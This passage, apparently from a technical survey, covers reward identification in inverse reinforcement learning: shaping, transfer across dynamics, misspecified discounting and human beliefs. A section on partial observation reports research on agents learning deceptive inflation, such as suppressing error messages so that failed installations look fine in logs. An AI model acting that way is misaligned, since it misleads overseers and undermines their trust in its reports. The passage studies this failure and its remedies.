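- Under T₂, the average reward of R₂ is L(s, a) for every state and action where T₁ and T₂ differ.

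The proof treats each state and action separately. The unknowns are the rewards R₂(s, a, s'), one for each next state, and they have to satisfy two linear equations:

Σ T₁(s' | s, a) · R₂(s, a, s') = Σ T₁(s' | s, a) · R₁(s, a, s')

Σ T₂(s' | s, a) · R₂(s, a, s') = L(s, a)

These equations could conflict only if one list of probabilities were a multiple of the other. Both lists add up to 1, so they would have to be identical, and the dynamics would be the same. If the dynamics differ, there is always a solution. In the example, with x for success and y for failure, the equations are 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8 and x = −11, which give y = 48.

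The theorem applies to all data that could be computed from Q-values, including demonstrations by any of the experts described earlier and judgements based on regret. It does not apply to comparisons of clips by summed reward, because these determine the reward of each possible transition.

The theorem doesn't imply that a learner will pick such a reward. A small change in the dynamics can change the average reward a lot only if the rewards are extreme. For the average to be −11 at p = 0.81, the reward would have to be −235.2 for success and 944.8 for failure. If a learner keeps all its rewards between −1 and 1, raising p from 0.80 to 0.81 can change an average reward by at most 0.02. This limit comes from the learner's restriction on rewards, since the extreme reward fits the data equally well.

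### Restricting the form of the reward

The proof works only for rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward has the form R(s, a), each state and action has only one unknown, which the first equation determines, so S'-redistribution is impossible.

This restriction alone doesn't make a reward transferable. The potential shaping that a learner may add to such a reward depends on the dynamics, so shaping that leaves the best actions unchanged under T₁ can change them under T₂. For example, the log-policy has the form R(s, a) and still failed when stay and move swapped effects.

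Fu, Luo and Levine, who introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning in 2018, therefore made the learned reward depend only on the current state. They showed that in a deterministic environment this restriction determines the true reward up to a constant, provided that the true reward also depends only on the state and that all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

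The second condition is needed because shaping must not make the reward depend on the next state. Φ must therefore have the same value at all states that can follow a given state. If all states are linked, Φ is the same everywhere and shaping only adds a constant.

A robot on a chessboard has to move one square up, down or sideways at every step. The squares it can reach in one step are either all black or all white, so no black square is linked to a white one. With γ = 0.9, lowering the reward of every black square by 10 and raising that of every white square by 9 leaves the robot's best route unchanged. If the robot can later stand still, the altered reward gives it 9 extra points for each step it stays on a white square.

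The two-state example can meet both conditions. The original reward depends on the next state, but it is equivalent to a reward of 1.11 for being in state 2 and 0 for state 1. The potential Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = −1.11 connects the two rewards. This state-only reward therefore works under all dynamics.

Restricting the reward to states fails if people care about the actions themselves. Suppose that each attempt to move also reduces the return by 2. At p = 1, the best plan is still to move to state 2 and stay there, so a state-only reward can explain a perfect expert's behaviour. If p falls to 0.1, each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of reaching a state worth 10, so a person would stay in state 1. An agent with the state-only reward would keep trying and get an expected return of −5.3 instead of 0.

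In principle, one can rewrite such a task with a state-only reward by adding states that record the last action. But Skalse and colleagues point out that the learner may have no data about these extra states. Even when the true reward depends only on the state, training may not find it. In the PointMaze experiment, the state-only reward failed in the maze where it was learned.

### Watching the expert in several environments

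Another remedy is to observe the same person under different dynamics. Suppose an entropy-regularised expert with a reward of the form R(s, a) acts first under T₁ and then under T₂. The behaviour under T₁ leaves the learner free to add any function of the form Φ₁(s) − γE₁[Φ₁(s')], where E₁ averages over next states under T₁. The behaviour under T₂ leaves a similar freedom. A reward that fits both sets of demonstrations can differ from the true one only by a function that has both forms:

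Φ₁(s) − γE₁[Φ₁(s')] = Φ₂(s) − γE₂[Φ₂(s')] for every s and a

Equal constants always solve this. If nothing else does, the two environments determine the reward up to a constant.

These are |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns, so the condition is that the coefficient matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. Rolland, Viano and colleagues gave this condition in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch had already stated essentially the same requirement in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Geometrically, each environment leaves a subspace of rewards undetermined, and the two subspaces may share only the constant rewards.

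The two-state example meets the condition with p = 1 and p = 0.5. The equations for staying give Φ₁(1) = Φ₂(1) and Φ₁(2) = Φ₂(2). The equation for moving from state 1 then becomes Φ₁(2) = 0.5Φ₁(1) + 0.5Φ₁(2), so both potentials must be constant.

Two environments are generally not enough if the reward depends on the next state. For a given state and action, there is then a separate reward for each possible next state, and the learner can get at most one average of these rewards from each environment. It therefore needs at least as many environments as there are states. With 100 states, that means at least 100 environments, so comparing clips is likely to be more practical.

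Meeting the rank condition doesn't guarantee that the learner can find the reward from a reasonable amount of data. Using the values at p = 1 turns both the original reward and its shaped version with Φ(2) = 5 into rewards of the form R(s, a). For example, an attempt to move from state 1 then gives 1 under the first reward and 5.5 under the second, whether or not it succeeds. At p = 1, a noisy expert with β = 1 still behaves the same under both rewards, but in a second environment it behaves differently under each.

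| Second environment | Better action, first reward | Better action, second reward | Choices needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 73.1% | 80.4% | about 150 |
| p = 0.99 | 73.1% | 73.2% | about 1 million |

The last column is the number of choices at which the gap equals two standard errors. Both pairs of environments satisfy the rank condition, but the second pair barely does. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replaced the yes-or-no condition with the principal angles between the undetermined subspaces. The larger these angles are, the less an error in the estimated policies affects the reward.

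### Choosing the environments

Changing the environment is often easier than getting more expert demonstrations. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily change an object's mass or friction, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose among a fixed set of dynamics so that few demonstrations are enough. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is entropy-regularised.

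The method measures how much small changes in the feature weights affect the best policy in each environment. If a change doesn't affect the policy, demonstrations in that environment can't reveal it. The method first goes through all the environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information about some combination of weights, relative to what earlier demonstrations have revealed about that combination.

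Villin and colleagues prove that after this warm-up, the loss in the worst of the available environments shrinks roughly as one over the number of demonstrations. The bound depends on how many dimensions of the reward the environments can reveal, but not on the number of environments. For simple rotation, their bound grows with the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, there is a further loss from any part of the reward that matters there but that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations can't reduce this loss.

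In the first experiment, each method learned from 100 simulated demonstrations in ten random environments with 20 states and five actions. The researchers then measured its worst loss over 1,000 new environments. The ten training environments differed from one another by similar amounts in some sets and by uneven amounts in others.

| Method | Worst loss × 100, similar differences | Worst loss × 100, uneven differences |
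|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Actively choosing environments helped most when a few of them were unusually informative. A reward learned from a single environment did worse than copying the expert's actions, contrary to the usual argument for learning rewards. The version without a warm-up did best, but the proof requires a warm-up, so the guarantee doesn't explain the best result.

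The second experiment used 100 random mazes with three possible goals. Active choice without warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as rotation did with 100. The active method often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. The expert wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that it has no preference among the squares it can reach.

The experts in both experiments were programs that followed the assumed model exactly. The method also has to compute good policies for every available environment, so a learner that doesn't know the dynamics would first have to explore each one.

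### Tasks with known rewards

In the repeated tasks that Amin and colleagues study, the agent knows everything except the person's own reward θ, which depends only on the state. The person acts optimally, and each task adds a known reward to θ. These added rewards make it possible to measure how much the person values each state.

If the agent can choose the tasks, it can use binary search. In the two-state example, suppose that θ(1) is fixed at 0 and θ(2) is 0.6. Each task starts in state 2, where one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it permanently to state 1.

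1. The first task adds nothing. The person stays in state 2, so θ(2) is at least 0.
2. The second task adds −0.5 for being in state 2. The person still stays, so θ(2) is at least 0.5.
3. The third task adds −0.75. The person leaves, so θ(2) is at most 0.75.

If θ(2) is known to lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine it to within 0.01. Seven are enough for any number of states, because one demonstration can cover starts in every state.

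A real agent usually cannot choose its tasks. In Amin and colleagues' second setting, the agent proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal loses more than ε. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the agent fits a new, smaller ellipsoid around the rest. With d unknown rewards, the agent makes at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) mistakes, however the tasks are chosen. For ten states and ε = 0.01, this is about 1,300. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than some constant times d log(1/ε).

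The agent may never learn θ. If every task is the same, one demonstration is enough for the agent to act well on all of them, and it learns nothing more about θ. Not knowing θ can cause mistakes only when a different task arrives, and the bound on mistakes includes those mistakes.

When the person can show only single trajectories, Amin and colleagues have them start from the state where the agent went wrong. If the person started over, they might never reach that state, and then the demonstration would not help the agent correct its mistake.

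### Combining kinds of feedback

A person can also give different kinds of feedback in each environment. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compare four kinds: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections of the agent's trajectory and emergency stops. They assume that the feedback has no errors and that the reward is a weighted sum of features, so each piece of feedback rules out some possible weights.

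In one example with five pieces of feedback, all of the same kind, demonstrations narrowed down the possible reward functions the most, because each one implies that the expert's choice was better than many alternatives. Comparisons are the most informative when feedback is unlimited, since a person can compare any two trajectories, including ones with different starting points.

Even unlimited feedback of every kind can leave the reward ambiguous if it all comes from one environment. For instance, if all routes through a building cross the same amount of carpet, people's feedback there can't show whether they mind the robot driving on carpet. Their feedback in a building with a route around the carpet would show this.

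Larian and colleagues' algorithm first lists every constraint on the weights that feedback in the training environments could provide. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most constraints not yet covered, then picks individual pieces of feedback in the same way. They tested it on simulated grid worlds and on a task with lava, using 50 environments for each and holding out ten. The learned rewards led to zero regret in the held-out grid worlds and nearly zero in the lava task. Choosing the same amount of feedback at random led to higher regret.

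The algorithm requires a teacher who already knows the true reward to select the feedback. The results show that a small amount of well-chosen feedback can be enough, but they don't show how a learner could work out what to ask. The experiments used only deterministic transitions and compared the algorithm only with random selection.

### When there is only one source environment

When a learner has demonstrations from one environment and can't get more, it has to choose among all the rewards that fit them. Picking any one of these is arbitrary, and looking for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss can be overly cautious and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose minimising the average loss across those rewards instead.

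A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so the policy with the smallest average loss across the rewards that fit the data is the one that is optimal for the average of those rewards. The set of these rewards is unbounded, so one has to limit it before taking an average. Lazzati and Metelli show that limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 makes some expert policies more likely than others before any data arrive. They limit the values and advantages instead, which removes this bias.

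For a perfect expert, the average reward is equivalent to 1 for each action the expert takes and 0 for the other actions in the same states. For an entropy-regularised expert, it is the log of the expert's policy. The free potential is as likely to be positive as negative in each state, so it averages to zero.

The learner can compute these rewards without knowing the dynamics. If the expert visits 100 states and reaches each of them in at least a tenth of its trajectories, 76 trajectories are enough to find the average reward for a perfect expert exactly, with 95 per cent confidence.

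But such rewards can transfer badly, as the log-policy did when the two actions swapped effects. Lazzati and Metelli ran a similar test in a grid where every arrow moves the agent in the opposite direction, and their agents tended to repeat the expert's actions. Averaging avoids arbitrary choices, but it treats a person who likes particular actions as at least as plausible as one who wants to reach a particular state.

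Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead rely on a normalisation to pick out one reward. The learner has demonstrations from a source environment and recorded transitions, without rewards, from the target environment. The obvious approach of estimating the reward and then planning with it carries any error in the estimate directly into the plan.

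Their alternative solves the Bellman equations of both environments together, as a minimax problem. One set of functions represents the unknown values, and a second set penalises violations of the equations. The penalties in the source environment also reflect how much an error there would affect the target. This cancels the direct effect of a small error in the source equation, leaving only an effect on the order of the error's square. Sampling errors in both environments remain, and the source data must cover the states and actions that matter in the target. Experiments in a sepsis simulator agreed with the theory.

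Solving the equations together doesn't help if the normalisation is wrong, because both approaches are meant to recover the same reward. In the earlier example, a learner that wrongly assumed staying earns 0 everywhere inferred a reward of 10 for moving out of state 1. If the actions swap effects, an agent with that reward can choose "move" in state 1 forever and collect 10 each time without leaving.

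### Which changes in the dynamics never matter?

One can also turn the question around and ask when two sets of dynamics lead to the same optimal actions for every possible reward. Batra (2026) answers this in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*. For rewards of the form R(s, a), it happens exactly when there is an invertible matrix L, with rows that add up to 1, such that

(I − γT₂^π)L = I − γT₁^π for every deterministic policy π

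Here I is the identity matrix, and T₁^π and T₂^π contain the transition probabilities between states under π. The matrix L converts the values of states under T₁ into their values under T₂.

If T₁ and T₂ always have the same optimal actions, L must exist. Suppose the reward is v(s) − γE₁[v(s')], where v is any function of the state. Every action is then optimal under T₁, and v is the optimal value function. Every action must therefore be optimal under T₂ too, with some value function w. Each policy's Bellman equation under T₂ gives w as a linear function of v. Since every policy is optimal, these linear functions must all be the same, and L is that function. Conversely, if L exists, every action has the same advantage under both sets of dynamics, so the optimal actions are the same.

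The two-state example has such a pair. In one environment, stay always works and move works half the time. In the other, move always works, but stay fails 5 per cent of the time and takes the agent to the other state. Suppose each step in state 2 earns 1 and each attempt to move carries a penalty. In both environments, the agent should leave state 1 exactly when the penalty is below 4.5. For any other reward of the form R(s, a), the optimal actions are also the same in both environments.

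Such pairs are not rare. If every transition has a positive probability and each state has m actions, the set of equivalent dynamics has 1/m as many dimensions as the set of all possible dynamics, or half as many when there are two actions.

State-only rewards distinguish fewer dynamics than R(s, a) does. Rewards that depend on the next state distinguish almost all dynamics, because they can be tied to one specific outcome of an action. In the example, a reward for choosing stay in state 1 and ending up in state 2 is worth nothing in the first environment but makes staying the best choice in the second. Batra proves that when rewards can depend on the next state, the optimal actions determine the transition probabilities exactly in every state with at least two actions.

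Environments with equivalent dynamics are also a poor choice for learning a reward from several environments. For every Φ₁, the two-environment equation has the solution Φ₂ = LΦ₁, so the second environment rules out no reward that the first allowed. Even an entropy-regularised expert would behave identically in both. A learner watching someone in the two environments above would see different outcomes, but would learn no more about a reward of the form R(s, a) than from either environment alone.

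## What goes wrong when the assumptions about people or the discount factor are false?

The learner takes the discount factor γ as known, along with the states and actions. But γ is partly an assumption about how much less people care about later rewards, and Skalse and Abate note that researchers usually pick its value somewhat arbitrarily. The learner also assumes a formula for people's mistakes, and often assumes that people know how the environment works and have seen everything that happened. If one of these assumptions is false, the learned reward may differ from the true one. This does no harm if the two are still in the same equivalence class.

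### The wrong discount factor

Take the two-state example with p = 1, and shape the reward at γ = 0.9 with Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = −5.

| Transition | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 → 2 | 1 | 0.9 × (−5) − 0 = −4.5 | −3.5 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 5 |
| 2 → 2 | 1 | 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5 | 1.5 |

At γ = 0.9 the best behaviour is the same as before. Staying in state 2 is worth 1.5/0.1 = 15, and leaving it is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. From state 1, moving is worth −3.5 + 0.9 × 15 = 10, and staying is worth 9.

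Now suppose an agent trains on the same shaped reward with γ = 0.5. Staying in state 2 forever is worth 1.5/(1 − 0.5) = 3, while leaving it and then staying in state 1 is worth 5. From state 1, staying is worth 0 and moving is worth −3.5 + 0.5 × 5 = −1. The agent therefore leaves state 2 and never goes back. Under the original reward it earns nothing, when it could have earned 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

To see why, write γ' for the new discount factor and split the shaping term in two:

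γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ'Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − γ')Φ(s')

The part in brackets is ordinary shaping at γ', so it doesn't change the best behaviour. The remaining term is an extra reward for arriving in s', which can change it. In the example this term is 0.4 × (−5) = −2, which turns the reward of 1 for arriving in state 2 into a penalty of 1. The shaped reward is therefore in the same equivalence class as the original reward at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.5. With this potential, the best behaviour reverses once γ' falls below 0.7. With Φ(2) = −1,000, it would reverse at any γ' below 0.899.

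The same problem arises when a person discounts differently from what the learner assumes. For example, a person might receive a reward of 3.5 for entering state 2, −1.5 for each further step there, −5 for leaving, and 0 for staying in state 1. At γ = 0.5 this person goes to state 2 and stays there, and each mistake reduces their total discounted reward by exactly 1. Their demonstrations, including the mistakes, look the same as those of a patient person with the original reward. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 may conclude that they like being in state 2, but at γ = 0.9 their true reward is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for arriving there.

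People may not have a constant γ. Skalse and Abate cite an extensive behavioural literature suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. In a simple version, a reward t steps away is worth 1/(1 + t) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way prefers a reward of 2 now to a reward of 3 one step later, which is worth 1.5 to them. But they prefer 3 in eleven steps (worth 0.25) to 2 in ten steps (worth 0.18). No constant γ fits both choices, because the first requires 3γ < 2 and the second requires 3γ > 2.

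### Which false assumptions are harmless?

Misspecification means that the learner's model of how the data arise is false. Skalse and Abate write f for the learner's model, which predicts a policy from a reward, and g for the way people really behave. With unlimited data, the learner learns a reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R⋆), where R⋆ is the true reward. They call f robust to misspecification with g if every such R_H is equivalent to R⋆. The definition also requires f to differ from g, to lead to an equivalent reward when f is correct, and to be able to produce every policy that g produces.

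They prove that if f meets the second requirement, it is robust to g exactly when people behave as f would predict for some reward equivalent to their own. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in a given environment or, more strictly, only if they rank all policies there the same way.

| The learner assumes | What is false | Are the optimal policies still right? | Is the full ranking still right? |
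|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational expert | Only β | Yes | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational expert | The formula for mistakes, though the best actions are still the likeliest | Yes | No |
| Entropy-regularised expert | Only the weight on entropy | Yes | Yes |
| Perfect expert | Anything | No | No |
| Any of these experts | γ or the dynamics | No | No |

("No" means that there is no guarantee, and a lucky learner may still get the right answer.)

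The perfect-expert model is so fragile because the learner treats everything the person does as optimal. A Boltzmann learner needs only the person's most frequent action to be the best one. Suppose an expert errs 10 per cent of the time in both states of the example, and the true losses from the two mistakes are 0.1 and 20. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers a loss of log 9, or about 2.2, for each mistake. It finds the best policy but doesn't learn that one mistake is far worse than the other.

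The entropy-regularised model is less robust to false assumptions than the Boltzmann model, because an entropy-regularised expert allows for their own future mistakes and so may choose a suboptimal action most of the time.

The last row of the table holds for every model that is unaffected by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, which includes nearly any sensible model. But restricting the possible rewards can help. For example, if only one transition has a non-zero reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so a wrong value may do no harm.

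### How large can the error be?

These results treat rewards as either equivalent or not, so a tiny error counts the same as a complete reversal. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead measure the error with a STARC distance, scaled so that rewards with opposite rankings are at distance 1. They prove that if the assumed γ is wrong by any amount, the learned reward cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true reward, unless actions have no effect in the environment. The same is true if the assumed dynamics are wrong for even one state and action.

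The two-state example shows where the 0.5 comes from. At γ = 0.5, the original reward and the impatient person's reward produce the same demonstrations, so the learner infers the same reward from both. At γ = 0.9, the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1, and any reward the learner infers must be at least 0.5 from one of them. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated rewards. By their formula, however, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards, while unrelated rewards are at 90 degrees, which is a distance of 0.71.

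They illustrate the effect of the dynamics with a grid in which the agent sometimes slips. When it tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. One reward function could give 1 for each of these moves, and another could give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. On the slippery grid the two differ only by S'-redistribution, but if the agent never slips, going right earns 1 under the first and −1 under the second.

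They also show that small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 gets a reward of 0.01 for arriving in state 2. They take the better action 50.25 per cent of the time. If the reward were −0.01, they would take the same action 49.75 per cent of the time. The gap would equal two standard errors only after about 40,000 choices, yet the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Excluding small rewards doesn't solve this, because shaping can make a reward large without affecting behaviour. But a person with such a weak preference loses little if the agent gets it wrong, at most 0.1 in total at γ = 0.9. The STARC distance doesn't reflect how small this loss is, because it removes the reward's scale.

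All three results describe the worst case, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single contrived pair of rewards can rule out a guarantee. If the assumed γ is 0.9 and the true one is 0.89, reversing the best behaviour in the two-state example requires a potential with magnitude above 100 and some rewards about 90 times as large as the originals. A learner that considers only rewards of modest size would not infer such large ones, but it is safe only if the true reward is also modest in size.

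The experimental results are less bleak than the theorems. Skalse and Abate report that Chan, Critch and Dragan ran simulations with various models of human irrationality and found that a wrong model of the human can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that a more accurate one causes smaller errors.

### People with false beliefs about the dynamics

A person who judges a robot may be wrong about what it can do. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors. A user who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for skipping the living room, even though that was the right decision. If the user believes the robot is meant to clean one room at a time, they may give it a high rating when it is stuck in the living room. These errors are systematic, so more ratings wouldn't correct them.

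Their method, GeReL, infers the person's reward and the person's beliefs together. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, and that the robot knows its own true dynamics. The person is assumed to work out how they would act, given their reward and their beliefs, and to rate the robot by how well its actions agree with that. For a demonstration of n steps,

expected rating = highest rating × [π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ)]^(1/n)

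where π is the noisy policy that the person has in mind. In the two-state example with β = 1, someone who wants the agent in state 2 and knows how the actions work gives "move, then stay" 73 per cent of the highest rating. Someone with the same wish who thinks the two actions have each other's effects gives it 27 per cent. A learner that assumes correct beliefs would conclude that the second person prefers state 1, the exact opposite of the truth.

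GeReL starts from a prior distribution over feature weights and over the transition probabilities that the person believes in. It then repeats three steps:

1. Draw several guesses, each consisting of a reward and a set of beliefs.
2. Compute the policy that each guess implies, and from it the ratings the person should have given.
3. Shift the distribution toward guesses that predict the actual ratings well.

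Gong and Zhang tested it in a 7-by-7 grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. The simulated raters thought either that up and down were reversed or that all four directions were rotated. The table gives the raw distance between the learned and true rewards.

| Method | Up and down reversed | Directions rotated |
|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 12.61 |
| Earlier joint method, adapted to ratings | 16.43 | 17.62 |
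| GeReL, assuming correct beliefs | 26.72 | 23.96 |
| Maximum-entropy method, assuming correct beliefs | 23.32 | 28.02 |

The pattern of the learned rewards is more informative than these raw distances, which alone don't show which methods learned rewards outside the equivalence class. When up and down were reversed, the two methods that assumed correct beliefs learned roughly the opposite of the true reward, while the other two got the pattern right.

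Gong and Zhang also ran a small study with people. Participants rated seven demonstrations of a robot that fetches coffee and can carry an umbrella in the rain, which risks spilling the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled one, and each group provided 12 valid responses. Before the ratings, participants thought the humanoid was more likely to spill (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale), although it was less likely to in the simulation. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). GeReL recovered both differences from the ratings, while the version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred that they cared more about the wheeled robot getting wet. With so few participants, this evidence is only preliminary.

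The method can't always distinguish a person's beliefs from their preferences. In the two-state example, a person who wants state 2 but confuses the two actions' effects gives every demonstration the same rating as a person who wants state 1 and understands the actions correctly, so only the prior can favor one explanation over the other. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that inferring beliefs as well makes the usual ambiguity worse. Asking people directly what they expect an action to do, as in the coffee study, would supply the missing information.

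The regret-based model of comparisons assumes that people judge a clip against optimal behaviour, but people may have their own idea of how capable the agent is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a study with people in which such beliefs significantly affected preferences and simple interventions could change the beliefs. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on such comparisons.) In synthetic experiments, results were often better when raters did not assume that the agent would act optimally. The paper also bounds the final policy's error by the gap between people's beliefs and an ideal set of beliefs, so a small gap causes limited error.

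### People who see only part of what happened

Someone who reviews an agent's work may see only a log or a summary. *When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such a person as forming a belief about what happened and comparing behaviours by their expected return under that belief. For each trajectory, a learner that assumes the person saw everything then infers G_obs, the return the person would expect given what they saw, instead of the true return G.

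An agent trained on G_obs tries to look good, which can differ from doing well. Write J for a policy's true expected return and J_obs for its expected G_obs. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which people overestimate its trajectories, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

If the trained policy has a lower J than the truly optimal one, its E⁺ must be higher or its E⁻ lower, because training maximised J_obs and so its J_obs is at least as high. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, in which the agent gives up true return to make a better impression. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. At least one of the two occurs whenever the learned reward is far enough outside the equivalence class to change the best policy. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same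 observation.

In one example, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can either stop or try to install a second program. A failed installation with a visible error message is worth 5 less than stopping. The agent can also suppress error messages, in which case a failure is worth, say, 10 less than stopping but leaves the same log. If the person thinks such a log conceals a failure less than half the time, they will on average rate it above a visible failure, and the agent learns to suppress the messages. When the installation is unlikely to succeed, the agent should stop, but a more suspicious person will rate the log from stopping below a visible failure, so the agent learns to attempt the installation with full logging.

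In another example, an agent can install a program. Compared with not trying, success is worth 5 and failure is worth −1. The default log shows only failures. A detailed log also confirms success, but reading it reduces the person's return by 1. If the installation succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the best policy is to install with the default log, for an expected return of 3.8. If the person takes an empty log to mean success more than 60 per cent of the time, the agent learns not to install anything. If they do so less often, it installs with the detailed log, for an expected return of 3.0.

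The proposed remedy is to include the person's beliefs in the model. If the learner knows what the person would believe after each possible observation, it can determine the expected return under each of those beliefs, up to a constant, from unlimited comparisons. Two reward functions remain indistinguishable only if the difference between their returns has the same average under every such belief.

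In the second example, this removes all ambiguity. The person can misread only the silent log, and the learner can infer the value of stopping from comparisons between other logs. It can then work out the value of a quiet success from how the person rates the silent log.

In the driver example, some ambiguity remains because a success looks the same to the person whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the person thinks the two cases are equally likely, the learner can add 100 to the reward for one and subtract 100 from the reward for the other without changing any predicted answer. This resembles S'-redistribution, except that it depends on the person's beliefs instead of the dynamics. It is more dangerous because the agent can choose which case happens, so the altered reward could make it suppress error messages every time.

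Lang and colleagues also prove that if no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. This is more encouraging than the results for a wrong γ or wrong dynamics, where some ambiguity always remains. But how small the error in the beliefs must be depends on the situation. In the second example, if the person thinks silence means success half the time and the learner assumes 45 per cent, the learner infers that a quiet success is worth 5.6 instead of 5. If the true figure is 2 per cent and the learner assumes 1, it infers 10.

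How to specify people's beliefs in realistic cases is still an open question, as Lang and colleagues note. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests a simpler step for cases where the AI system understands the observations no better than the person does. The learner trains the reward model only on what the person saw, so that the model doesn't attribute people's answers to things they never saw. The paper says that, in theory, the model could then also judge full trajectories correctly. *RLHS* (2025) argues that the problem is wider, and that misalignment arises whenever people are very uncertain about what happened or what will happen next.

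### Learning the model of the person

To learn from data how people behave, instead of assuming it, a learner needs some behaviour for which it already knows the reward. Otherwise, a person who goes to state 2 may want to be there and act sensibly, or may want to avoid it and always do the opposite of what would help. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that looking for the simplest combination of reward and behaviour model can't rule out degenerate explanations like the second.

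In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on such examples. Each training task comes with recorded behaviour and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. One part of the network condenses the behaviour into a code for the task, and another uses this code to predict the reward of any state. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions. The behaviour can be anything that carries information about the goal, including gestures. The method can infer the reward without a formula for the dynamics, but the agent still has to learn how to act on it.

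They prove that, as the training data grow, the predicted reward converges to the average of all rewards that could lie behind the behaviour, weighted by their probability. A policy that is optimal for this average has the highest expected return that the behaviour allows. This guarantee has several conditions:

- The true reward is continuous, returns are bounded, and the sets of states and actions are closed and bounded.
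- The network can represent the average reward.
- The training tasks come from the same distribution as the new task, including the way people behave.
- The labelled states cover the whole state space.

If half the people who behave in a certain way want state 2 and the other half want equally strongly to avoid it, the average of their reward functions is zero everywhere. This average is the best guess available, but it is not in either group's equivalence class.

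In the experiments, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target point or move an object to a target point. The demonstrations for the reaching task all had the same errors: they started in the wrong place and circled a wrong target. The score is the average fraction of the initial distance to the goal that the agent closed, so 1 is perfect.

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching | Moving an object |
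|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.495 | 0.018 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 0.792 | 0.269 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.866 | 0.768 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.930 | 0.784 |
| Agent trained on the true reward | – | 0.957 | 0.903 |

Three imitation methods that assume competent demonstrations scored between −0.93 and −1.81 on the reaching task, which means they ended up further from the goal than they started. In another test, the only clue to where the object should go was a hand reaching toward the spot. Supervised reward inference scored 0.822, and the other methods scored about zero.

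All the behaviour in these tests came from scripted programs, and the new tasks resembled the training tasks. Schwarzer and colleagues also found that if the labelled states miss a region the agent might explore, the network can give that region a falsely high reward, which the agent then exploits. Someone also has to supply the true rewards for training. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that people could label goals or preferences where no formula exists, but those people may have the same false beliefs and partial views that cause problems elsewhere.

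It is unclear how far this method avoids the sensitivity to small errors. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) that, with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the behaviour model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward's parameters. Skalse and Abate object that this result measures the raw distance between parameters, which can be large even when two rewards are equivalent. Their theorems avoid that objection but allow the learner to infer any reward that fits. A network trained on ordinary tasks is unlikely to predict the extreme rewards on which the worst cases depend. It can still be badly wrong about a person who behaves differently from those in its training data, such as someone who points at what they want the robot to avoid.
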